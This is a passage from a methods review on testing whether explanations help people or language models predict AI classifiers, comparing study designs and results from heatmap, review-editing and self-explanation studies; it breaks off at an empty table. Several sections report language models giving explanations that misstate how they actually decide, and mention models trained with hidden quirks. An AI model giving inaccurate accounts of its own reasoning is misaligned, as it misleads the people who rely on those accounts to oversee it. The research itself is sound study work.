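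The numbers of people involved can be very different. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 13 points and a correlation of 0.55 between two tests, roughly as in the study of Amazon reviews. For an 80% chance of detecting a four-point gain at the 5% significance level, an experimenter would need about this many people:

| Design | People needed |
|---|---|
| One group, tested before and after explanations | 75 |
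| Two groups, tested once | 332 |
| Two groups, tested once, with an adjustment for an earlier test | 232 |

The cheapest design is the one that can't tell the explanation gain from a practice effect.

### Random groups with an earlier test

The last row of the table combines the two approaches. The experiment would go like this:

1. Everyone studies some examples without explanations, then predicts the model's outputs for a set of test items.
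2. The experimenter randomly assigns people to explanations, no explanations or, if there is money for a third group, placebo explanations.
3. All groups study the same further examples, each in its own condition.
4. Everyone predicts the outputs for a different set of test items, with no explanations in view.

The earlier test shows how good each person was at the start, so the experimenter can correct for any difference between the groups. With *E* and *C* again standing for the average scores with and without explanations, the estimate is

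$$(E_2-C_2)-b\,(E_1-C_1)$$

where *b* is the number of points by which the later score tends to rise for each extra point on the earlier test. Setting *b* to 0 ignores the earlier test, and setting it to 1 subtracts one group's change from the other's. The best value usually lies in between, because someone's lead on the earlier test is partly luck. Suppose the group with explanations goes from 64% to 72% and the other from 62% to 68%. With a *b* of 0.55, the estimated gain is 4 − 0.55 × 2, or 2.9 points. Full subtraction would give 2 points, which over-corrects for a head start that would probably have shrunk anyway.

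This reduces the number of people needed by a fraction *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the earlier and later tests. The reduction is 30% when *r* is 0.55, but only 16% when *r* is 0.4. The correlation in the study of Amazon reviews came from asking about the same ten reviews twice, and different items would probably give a lower one. Subtracting the full earlier score from the later one is riskier, because it makes the estimate noisier than ignoring the earlier test if the two tests have similar spreads and *r* is below 0.5.

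Two studies come close to this design. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups and tested them before and after the explanations, but every group received explanations. Shymanski and colleagues compared groups that received real, placebo or no explanations, but didn't test anyone before the explanations began.

Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, note that survey researchers mostly measure opinions only once, after the treatment, because they worry that asking beforehand will change the result. The preprint, *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, reports six studies in which measuring people repeatedly made the estimates much more precise and introduced little or no bias.

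*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, a larger re-test with 13,163 American adults, did find that effects were consistently a little smaller when people had answered beforehand. The researchers still recommend measuring beforehand in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the bias. That advice may not fully apply to experiments on explanations, because people learn about a classifier by trying to predict its outputs, while stating an opinion twice teaches them very little. People who have already worked out part of the classifier's rule have less left to learn from a heatmap.

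## Testing with the explanation visible or removed

An experimenter also has to decide whether people can see explanations while they make their predictions. Colin and colleagues took the heatmaps away before the test, while Nguyen kept the highlighted words on the screen. One reason to remove explanations is that they can leak the model's output, but the choice matters even when they can't, because the two tests measure different abilities.

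A test that keeps the explanation visible measures aided performance, which is what people can work out about a model while reading an explanation. Removing the explanation makes it a test of retained learning, which is what people have taken from earlier explanations and can apply to an input without one. Someone can do well on the first test and badly on the second if they follow each explanation without learning how the model behaves.

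### Which uses call for which test

A model has to run before anyone can explain its output, so people usually see the output and the explanation together and have no need to predict the output. They are more likely to wonder, like the rejected loan applicant, what a change to the input would do, and the counterfactual test suits that question. Forward simulation with a visible explanation is harder to match to a real task, but it does show whether people can understand the explanation at all.

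In some tests of aided performance, participants predict behaviour that hasn't happened yet. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, 29 participants predicted an AI agent's next move and had the explanation in view for their second prediction. Their large improvement therefore doesn't show that they could predict the agent better later without the explanation.

Removing the explanation during testing suits studies of people who have to predict what a model will do before it runs. An engineer choosing test cases, for example, has to guess where the model will fail. Others may see explanations during a training course and then work with a product that doesn't show any.

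One experiment can measure both abilities. Let *A* be a group's accuracy, with one subscript for the study phase and one for the test, where *E* stands for explanations and 0 for none. Then

$$\text{aided gain}=A_{EE}-A_{00},\qquad \text{retained gain}=A_{E0}-A_{00}$$

Suppose people who never see explanations score 60%, people who see them throughout score 80%, and people who see them only before the test score 63%. The explanations add 20 percentage points while they are visible and 3 after they are removed.

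The retained gain can understate what people learned, because participants who lose their explanations also have to change how they do the task. Those used to going straight to the highlighted words must now read whole reviews, which the group without explanations has done from the start.

### Editing hotel reviews

Arora and colleagues watched the same people work with explanations and without them. They randomly assigned 173 online workers to seven groups of about 25, two of which received no explanations. Each worker spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews of hotels, which a classifier had labelled genuine or fake. For each training review, the worker:

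1. read the review and guessed the classifier's output;
2. saw the output, the classifier's confidence and, in the groups with explanations, the review with the influential words highlighted;
3. had up to three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident or changed its output, without changing what the review said about the stay.

The output, confidence and highlights updated while the worker typed. The test reviews had no highlights, but the output and confidence still updated, so workers in every group could find a good edit by trial and error. Workers averaged 7.5 edits per review, so they saw outputs for about 225 different texts, compared with the 16 examples that Hase and Bansal's participants studied.

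Arora and colleagues added the editing task because they consider prediction very difficult after only a few examples. To predict an output, a person has to know how all the words in a review combine, but knowing one or two strong associations may be enough to change it.

The simpler of the two classifiers adds up a fixed weight for each word, so highlighting words by weight describes it accurately. For the other classifier, the large language network BERT, one group saw highlights from LIME and another saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. Two more groups saw explanations from a "student", a simple word-weight model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. The student matched BERT's output on 88.2% of those reviews. One of these groups saw only highlights based on the student's weights. The other also saw a list of global cue words, which were the 20 words the student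 associated most strongly with genuine reviews and the 20 it associated most strongly with fake ones.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Outputs flipped in training | Outputs flipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Simple | Its own word weights | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT | LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
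| BERT | Student's word weights | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| BERT | Student's word weights and global cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

When workers could see the simple classifier's weights, their rate of flipping outputs was 28.5 percentage points higher than the control group's. After the weights were removed, the difference fell to one point. A study that ended after the training phase would have reported a large benefit from the weights. For Integrated Gradients, the difference fell from 8.6 points to 1.2.

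Training with the weights may have had a small effect on a finer measure, the drop in the simple classifier's confidence. In the test, workers who had trained with the weights lowered that confidence by about three points more than the control group did. Arora and colleagues report this difference as significant at the 5% level in their text but only at the 10% level in their table. The 95% confidence interval in the table runs from −0.2 to 6.0 points, which includes zero, so it is consistent with the 10% level but not the 5% level.

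### Why the cue words carried over

The global cue words are the exception. Workers who had seen them flipped BERT's outputs more often than the control group, by 25.6 points in training and still by 19.2 points in the test. Adjusting for which reviews people got in the test reduced the latter difference to 18.7 points, with an interval from 10.8 to 26.6. In both training and the test, about a fifth of these workers' edits involved a word from the list, so they evidently remembered some of the words.

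The list was probably much easier to learn than the highlights because it stayed the same for all 20 training reviews, while the highlights changed with every review. The list also described BERT's general tendencies instead of its reasons for one output. The experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and generality, but both make it more likely that people can use what they remember. The student's highlights without the list led to a lead of about nine points in the test, but this was not significant at the 5% level.

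Workers in the LIME group followed the explanation but gained nothing from it, even while they could see it. The first word they replaced in a review was among the most strongly highlighted fifth of words 67% of the time. That is the highest rate Arora and colleagues report for any group, and far above the 20% expected if highlights made no difference.

None of the explanations improved prediction. Workers guessed BERT's output correctly between 55.7% and 60.5% of the time with explanations and 57.1% without. These figures combine training and test reviews, which is partly reasonable because workers always guessed before they saw anything about that review. But they made their first guess before seeing any explanation, and on average they had seen only ten of the twenty when they guessed. If accuracy had risen steadily with each explanation, the combined figure would show about half of the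 final improvement. Arora and colleagues call their result stronger evidence against explanations than earlier failures because workers could try out so many inputs, but the averaging weakens that claim somewhat.

The group with the cue words was the best at flipping BERT's outputs and the worst at predicting them, although its prediction score of 55.7% isn't reliably lower than the control group's. A worker can flip an output by inserting one word that BERT strongly associates with the other class, and the live display shows whether it worked. Knowing the cue words doesn't help much in predicting the output for a new review that contains a few words from each list and a hundred from neither. Editing is therefore a useful test of whether people can manipulate a classifier, but it can't replace a test of simulatability.

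### Heatmaps that stay on the screen

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Baer, Zhang and colleagues, measures aided performance because its 200 participants saw heatmaps during both training and the test. After each of the 20 training plots, participants learned how the AI had classified it. Only this feedback was removed for the 20 test plots.

No real AI made the classifications. The researchers generated each plot as a randomly wandering line of 200 points and added either a peak, for Class A, or a valley, for Class B. The added feature was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. Since the line also wandered into peaks and valleys of similar size, participants needed the heatmap to know which one determined the class.

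A fully correct heatmap marked where the added feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. The feature's position was unrelated to the class, so people could not tell the class from the colours. The usual reason for hiding explanations during a test, that they may give away the answer, therefore did not apply. Without the heatmap, even someone who understood the rule perfectly would not have known where to apply it. A test without explanations makes sense only if people can use what they learned without them.

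The researchers made a heatmap less correct by moving it sideways, so it covered only part of the real feature and some of the irrelevant line next to it.

| Overlap with the real feature | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

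Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data were consistent with anything from a 14.8-point loss to a 1.7-point gain.

Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of ten points or more in accuracy between 70% and 55% overlap. Accuracy may have levelled off because people at 70% overlap were already within five points of chance. To lose another ten points, they would have had to do worse than guessing, which is unlikely unless the heatmaps systematically pointed them to the wrong class. Baer and colleagues instead see the result as a sign of a threshold, below which more errors in the heatmap no longer matter.

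### What a missing group leaves open

Every participant in this experiment had a heatmap, so the explanation gain is unknown even for the fully correct heatmaps. The near-chance score at 55% overlap may mean that the displaced heatmaps were useless. In that case, people without heatmaps would also have scored about 52%, and the correct heatmaps added about 17 points. The displaced heatmaps may instead have distracted people from features they would otherwise have noticed. If people without heatmaps would have scored 60%, for example, the correct heatmaps added nine points and the worst ones lowered scores by more than seven.

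The design of the plots makes the first reading more plausible, because the researchers sized the features so that they would not stand out. But the researchers only expected the features to be hard to see, and a fifth group with bare plots would have tested this. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the heatmaps were useless or distracting.

*Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a similar test that did include a group without explanations. Participants predicted whether a classifier had labelled each of eight inputs as forged or authentic. One group saw only the inputs, while the others had to press a button during the test to reveal each explanation, which let the experimenters check whether people had looked at it. That check would be useful in any test of aided performance, since an explanation can't help people who ignore it.

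### The people who learned the rule

Few people in the group with fully correct heatmaps scored near its average of 69.0%. Of the 51 people in that group, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test plots correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heatmaps at 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poor heatmaps therefore mostly reduced the number of people who learned to predict accurately, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Those who learned did so quickly, and the group with correct heatmaps was reliably above chance, on average, by the seventh training plot.

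After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Only 37 of the 200 named the peaks and valleys. Of the 23 people who had done so well with correct heatmaps, only 12 named them, while nine described a different pattern and two described none. Some may have learned to match the shape under the coloured region to a class without being able to put this into words. Another 23 people, across all four groups, described only the heatmap, for example writing that the AI looked at the hot areas. They may not have realised that the line underneath mattered.

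Explanations can also improve people's verbal accounts of an AI without improving their predictions. *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations* (2024) compared two versions of the explanations for an AI that plays games. The group that used the redesigned version understood more concepts about the AI's behaviour, but was no more accurate than the other group over 17 predictions of the AI's next move, and may have been less accurate. Experimenters who care about both understanding and prediction therefore have to test each of them.

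People's sense of understanding was also a poor guide to how well they could predict the AI. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to guesswork. Ratings of understanding were clearly related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlations were no higher than 0.43.

### Learning a task from an AI

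Two studies from 2025 removed AI support partway through and measured how well people could then do a task alone. Neither measured how well people could predict a model.

In *Benefits of Machine Learning Explanations* (2025), 458 people tried to predict the next symbol in a fixed but slightly noisy sequence over 80 trials. Some had advice from an AI, some had advice with explanations, and some had no help. The help ended after 40 trials. People with explanations learned faster than the other two groups and recovered better once the help was gone, although the benefit was much smaller on harder tasks.

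Recording every trial can reveal a sudden drop in accuracy when support ends and a gradual recovery afterwards, which a single average would hide. The recovery is hard to interpret, however, because people can keep learning from the sequence itself during the last 40 trials. Accuracy just after support ends is a better measure of what they had retained.

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether wrong explanations harm later unaided work, in *Don't Be Fooled: The Misinformation Effect of Explanations in Human–AI Collaboration* (not the similarly titled 2023 paper on leakage). The 160 participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six buildings alone, then twelve in one of four conditions, then six more alone. The AI, GPT-4o, always gave the right style in this experiment, but for one group its explanations described features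 of a different style.

| Support for the twelve buildings | Accuracy on those twelve | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Change from the first test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, wrong explanations impair people's ability to do the task afterwards. The evidence for this is weak. In the last test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored nine points lower than those who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .085), and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the data don't support their hypothesis. Most of the gap was there from the start, and the two groups' improvements differed by only 2.5 points, or about one building for every seven people.

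Spitzer and colleagues also point to the steep fall in accuracy when the support ended. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points among people who had received wrong explanations and by 22.5 points among people who had received advice without explanations. The advice was always right, so anyone could do well on the twelve buildings by copying it, and the fall mainly shows that people no longer had the answers in front of them.

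The descriptions people gave of the three styles at the end provide better evidence of harm. People who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6% for correctness, compared with 62.4% for those who had received advice alone (*p* = .046), but they did not do significantly worse than people who had received no support.

Someone who learns to recognise Art Deco may still not know which buildings GPT-4o would get wrong, so the study can't show whether wrong explanations make people worse at predicting an AI. It does show that aided performance can be a misleading sign of learning, since the group with wrong explanations got 86% right with support and 63% without.

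Researchers who design AI assistance sometimes treat correct answers and learning as separate goals. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that chooses what kind of help to give with each question. One version is designed to help people answer the current question correctly, another to help them learn, and a third to do both.

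One kind of help gives people an explanation but no recommendation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), for instance, participants learned that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates and had to work out which answer this supported. According to the 2024 paper, earlier research had found that such help improves learning without lowering accuracy, though only with an AI that was right. Baer and colleagues' training phase is similar, because participants saw the heatmap and had to make a prediction before they found out the class.

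### The problem of memory

The main objection to removing explanations is that people may fail the test because they have forgotten the explanations, a difficulty some of Hase and Bansal's participants reported. Someone who can consult an explanation while working wouldn't have this problem. A test from memory will therefore underrate an explanation that is useful but hard to remember.

Arora and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting by interleaving the two phases, with one test review after every two training reviews. Workers had therefore seen an explanation only minutes before each test review. They still lost almost all the benefit of the simple classifier's weights, which suggests that forgetting isn't the only problem. The highlighted words may have helped little with the next review, as with LIME's weights for film reviews. Interleaving can't rule out forgetting altogether, because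 workers still have to remember what they learned from the first review for up to an hour and a half.

Interleaving also means that the average test score combines performance from different stages of training. Workers answered their first test item after two explanations and their last after twenty. An experimenter can report scores for early and late items separately, but with ten items per person, each score would rest on few answers.

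Another remedy is to let people consult the examples they studied, as Colin and colleagues did. In *VisionLogic* (2025), which tests explanations of image classifiers, participants study pictures with explanations and outputs, then predict outputs for new pictures without explanations. A reference panel lets them look back at the studied examples at any time. A good score no longer shows that people have learned a rule, since they may just be comparing each new picture with the old ones. The test therefore suits people who will have documentation at work, but is a poor match for people who have to react from memory.

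*VisionLogic* has an easily avoided weakness in its instructions, which tell participants that anyone who sees no explanation image is in the control group and should try their best. Participants who know they have the less interesting version of the task may try less hard, which would make the explanations look more helpful than they are.

Experimenters can also measure memory directly. In *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (2025), participants said aloud which features they remembered as relevant to an AI's decision, then indicated whether each of ten variables had raised or lowered the estimated risk. Questions like these would be easy to add to a prediction test. If people remember LIME's weights and still mispredict the classifier, the weights are probably of little use for prediction. If they have forgotten the weights, experimenters can't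 tell from a low score whether the weights would have helped.

These results concern memory over minutes. Participants took five to eight minutes in Colin and colleagues' study, about twelve in Baer and colleagues' and about fifteen in Spitzer and colleagues', while Arora and colleagues' longer sessions lasted 90. None of the four studies tested people again on a later day, so they offer no direct evidence about whether an operator can still predict a system months after a training course.

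A delayed test would need a control group too, because people also forget examples that came without explanations. Suppose accuracy falls over a week from 75% to 66% in the group that saw explanations and from 68% to 62% in the group that didn't. The first group lost nine points, but the gain from explanations shrank by only three, from seven points to four. The gain could also grow over time if the explanations gave people a short rule, which may be easier to remember than fifteen pictures.

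## Language models that explain themselves or replace the human predictor

A large language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by justifying the answer afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). These explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though they are easy to read. Researchers therefore test them in much the same way as they test word weights and heatmaps.

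The usual test is a form of counterfactual simulation. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and perhaps its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. In one item from Hong and Roth's study, the model had answered no to "Can you substitute the pins in a bowling alley lane with Dustin Hoffman's Oscars?" The related question was whether you could do so if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The model's explanation mentioned that Oscars have the wrong shape and weight, which suggests the model would now answer yes. But it also mentioned that the game would damage them, which suggests the model would still answer no.

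The second question is new, but the explanation of the first answer stays on the screen, so the test measures aided performance.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this test to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Chen and colleagues measured predictors' accuracy only with explanations, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Mayne and colleagues added a no-explanation baseline, as did Hong and Roth.

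Mayne and colleagues also object to some of the related questions, which a language model wrote. In one case, a model's explanation was that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The related question was whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer requires knowing the weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't include.

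### Two points more accurate and much more confident

Hong and Roth used 50 yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answers and explanations. Each question had seven related questions, three written by language models and four made by specific kinds of edit, such as replacing "all" with "some". The 28 participants, student volunteers who mostly used language models frequently, made 700 predictions without explanations and 700 with them.

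| Related question | Without explanations | With explanations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% | −2 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% | +1 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Premise changed with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% | +4 |
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% | +6 |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% | +4 |
| Quantity or strength changed | 82% | 84% | +2 |
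| All | 61.4% | 63.4% | +2.0 |

The overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If all the predictions were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, which is larger than the gain.

The same people evidently made both sets of predictions in a fixed order, which makes this a pre-post design. In the instructions for the second phase, the researchers thank them for "continuing" and promise the same questions with an explanation added. The 2.6-point gain would be statistically significant if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions changed between the phases, but Hong and Roth report neither that number nor a significance test. They also had no control group, so a gain this small might come from attempting the same questions a second time.

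The results for people don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for both people and language models. People's accuracy fell for one kind of question and stayed the same for another, and the overall gain could easily be chance. Hong and Roth's description in the body of the paper, "modest and uneven improvements", is closer to the evidence.

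Participants' confidence changed far more, rising on a 5-point scale from 3.21, just above "moderately confident", to 4.38, between "confident" and "very confident". Yet they were still wrong more than a third of the time. Hong and Roth cite one participant's written comment as a case where a plausible detail in an explanation leads people away from a correct prediction. The participant noticed that the model had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

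A mistake in the guidelines may have affected both results. Participants read that the explanation would give the model's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but it was about the first question. The explanation about the Oscars ends with "So the answer is no." Anyone who took the guidelines literally could have copied that answer with great confidence, even if the model's answer to the follow-up question was yes.

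### Language models that may decline to guess

Hong and Roth also used two language models as stand-in predictors, the weaker GPT-3.5 and the stronger GPT-4.1. On average, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains aren't directly comparable to the two-point gain for people, because people had to answer yes or no, while the models could decline to guess, and declining counted as wrong.

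The table shows how much this matters when the predictors read GPT-4's chains of thought and GPT-4 also wrote the related questions. The last row in each half uses coin tosses as the answers to declined questions.

| Stand-in predictor | Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Questions answered | 56.6% | 91.4% |
| Weaker | Right when answering | 84.3% | 88.2% |
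| Weaker | Right out of all questions | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Weaker | With coin tosses | 69% | 85% |
| Stronger | Questions answered | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Stronger | Right when answering | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Stronger | Right out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |
| Stronger | With coin tosses | 78% | 85% |

The explanations mainly led the language models standing in for human predictors to answer more questions. Their accuracy on the questions they answered rose by only two to four points. If the declined questions are answered by coin toss, the gains shrink by half, to about 16 and 7 points.

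The stand-ins also agreed poorly with people about individual questions. The weaker one made the same prediction as the human participant 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. For the stronger one, the published figures average about 57% in both phases. If a stand-in is right 80% of the time and a person 63%, they will agree on about 58% of yes-or-no questions if their errors are unrelated (0.8 × 0.63 + 0.2 × 0.37), so there is little sign that people and the stand-ins found the same questions difficult.

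In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used GPT-5 mini in place of human predictors to compare kinds of explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Chains of thought raised its accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. The two kinds had been about equally useful in the earlier study, so neither is reliably better across tasks.

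Some of the other explanations identified the part of the passage that most influenced the answer. Identifying a sentence added 10 to 17 points, while identifying individual words made almost no difference. When another language model rewrote the influential evidence as a more fluent sentence, the gain was only about two points, so fluent wording isn't enough to make an explanation useful.

### Explanations from other models

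Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a self-driving car should save. To avoid odd edits, they paired each case with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and chest pain.

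Five smaller or cheaper language models served as predictors. Each predicted the explained model's answer to the second case twice, once given only that model's answer to the first case and once given its explanation too. Explanations improved predictions of all 18 explained models, with average gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

Because a predictor that starts at 90% has less room to improve than one that starts at 60%, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible. If $A_{E}$ is accuracy with explanations and $A_{0}$ accuracy without them, then

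$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{E}-A_{0}}{1-A_{0}}$$

For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%, removing just over a third of the errors. This normalised gain of 36.5% (10.8/29.6) was the highest among the 18 models. The lowest was 11.0%, for Qwen 3 0.6B.

A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so in practice no explanation could bring this measure to 100%. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach 77.8%. The measured value was 35.6%, so the model's inconsistency accounts for only part of the gap between that value and 100%.

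The averages also hide some very misleading explanations. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors made a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving so that it killed four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women switched places, it chose to swerve, although its explanation implied that it would not.

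An explanation could improve predictions over the no-explanation baseline without containing any information specific to the model that wrote it. For example, any sensible discussion of heart disease might remind the predictor which symptoms matter. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the three best models in each family.

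| Family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better than other families' explanations in every family, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other families' explanations provided about nine-tenths as much benefit. In ordinary percentage points, the advantage of a model's own explanation is probably between half a point and a little over one.

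Other models' explanations contain information about the case and about why a model might give that answer, so they aren't placebos. The source of this information matters a great deal if the goal is to find out whether a model's account of itself is true, but not if the goal is only to predict the model better. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* has a similar result. Llama 3's chains of thought added 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini was predicting Llama, and 18.2 on average when it was predicting the other two models.

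The gain also depended on the predictor. The three weaker predictors were right 65% to 68% of the time without explanations and gained 11 to 12 points with them. The two stronger ones started at 78% to 79% and gained about five points. The weaker predictors also had a larger normalised gain, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement, at about a third compared with just under a quarter for the stronger ones. A measured gain therefore reflects both the explanation and the predictor.

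### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no such benefit on a harder kind of test. They looked for unexpected behaviour in language models' responses to real users' requests. Gemma 3 27B, for example, said a short piece of code produced numbers from 2 to 9, when it produces numbers from 2 to 11. An AI agent then edited the request and collected 30 new responses to each version. The error appeared in 26 of the 30 responses to the original request, but in only one of the 30 after the agent renamed two parameters in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

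The predictor read the original conversation and judged whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Five language models, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions with and without explanations from the model that had behaved unexpectedly.

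Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Neither model's explanations improved the predictions. The researchers then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations that the investigating agent had written after its experiments. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, these explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Strong predictors already did well from the conversation alone and were capable enough to work out what a wrong claim implied.

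Qwen3-8B was also one of the 18 models in Mayne and colleagues' study, where its explanations added 8.1 points. The model alone is therefore unlikely to explain the different results, although Karvonen and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since they used open-ended conversations while Mayne and colleagues used orderly records with a few features.

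How they chose the items probably matters too. They selected behaviour because it was unexpected, so a sensible-sounding explanation is more likely to be wrong than it would be for a routine medical judgement. The edits that made no difference were also ones the investigating agent had selected as worth trying, so a predictor can't dismiss them as implausible. In the heart disease questions, by contrast, general knowledge of what matters helps a predictor a lot, which would explain why other models' explanations worked nearly as well. The positive result may hold for routine decisions, but people are most likely to want an explanation when a model does something strange.

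Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none led to better predictions than reading the conversation did. All three had seemed useful in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to have hidden quirks.

### Students that learn with explanations and take the test without them

In all these experiments, the predictor can read the explanation while answering. *Evaluating Explanations* describes a test of retained learning in which a trained program, called the student, learns to imitate the model being explained, called the teacher:

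1. The teacher labels a set of texts.
2. One student learns from the texts and the teacher's labels.
3. A second student of the same kind learns from the same texts and labels, along with highlights that mark the words behind each label.
4. Both students predict the teacher's labels for new texts without highlights.

This is the held-out design with programs in place of people, which allows thousands of training examples instead of the 16 that Hase and Bansal's participants had. But a program can use explanations that would be useless to a person. If the teacher sent the student all its internal numbers, the student could imitate the teacher perfectly. The researchers therefore allowed only explanations that people could read, such as highlighted words, and used students with different internal structures.

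The measured gain depends heavily on how the student model uses the highlights. In one experiment, people provided both the labels and the highlights for film reviews. A student trained on 600 reviews without highlights was 75.5% accurate. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when the student was trained to focus on the highlighted words, but was 75.2% when it learned to reproduce the same highlights as a second task. With 1,200 reviews, focusing on the highlighted words added 2.9 points and reproducing the highlights added 1.4.

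Of seven methods for explaining text classifiers, Integrated Gradients and an attention-based method helped the student models most, while LIME and simple gradient heatmaps helped least. The ranking was fairly similar across students. It fits part of Arora and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews, where people who saw highlights from Integrated Gradients changed the classifier's output more often than people who saw LIME's. But neither method made those people better at predicting the classifier, so we can't conclude from a student's improvement that people will improve too.

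*ConSim* uses language models instead of specially trained students. It tests explanations based on concepts, which are patterns in a classifier's internal activity that the researchers represent with a few words. In the first phase, the language model reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the classifier's most important concepts. In the second, it reads examples with the classifier's outputs, with or without an explanation of each. In the third, it predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts without explanations of those texts.

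Running 24,560 variations of this experiment with GPT-4o mini cost about $7 in total. Three of the five methods for finding concepts ranked above the no-explanation baseline, and two ranked below it.

GPT-4o mini's prior knowledge had a large effect on the results. When the classes had their real names, such as "surgeon" for a short biography, the researchers detected no difference between the conditions with and without explanations, probably because GPT-4o mini could work out the right answer from the text and use it as its prediction. When they replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. An experimenter who used only the real names would have concluded that the explanations were useless.

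Two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked the methods almost identically, so the ranking is less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o mini. But three language models could agree and still differ from people, and *ConSim* acknowledges that there is no proof people would produce the same ranking.

### Programs and people on the same tasks

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes training a program, called an agent, on the information that people would receive in a study. The agent then makes predictions for new inputs and, unlike the students in *Evaluating Explanations*, receives an explanation of each one. If the agent can't use an explanation, researchers can drop it before they pay any participants.

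The paper compares agents with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, judging whether the output would rise if one feature increased, and detecting whether the model's training data contained a particular error. The human results for the first task come from Hase and Bansal's income records. For the other two, the researchers recruited 20 online workers for each condition. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so people can inspect each contribution directly.

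| Task | Information | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
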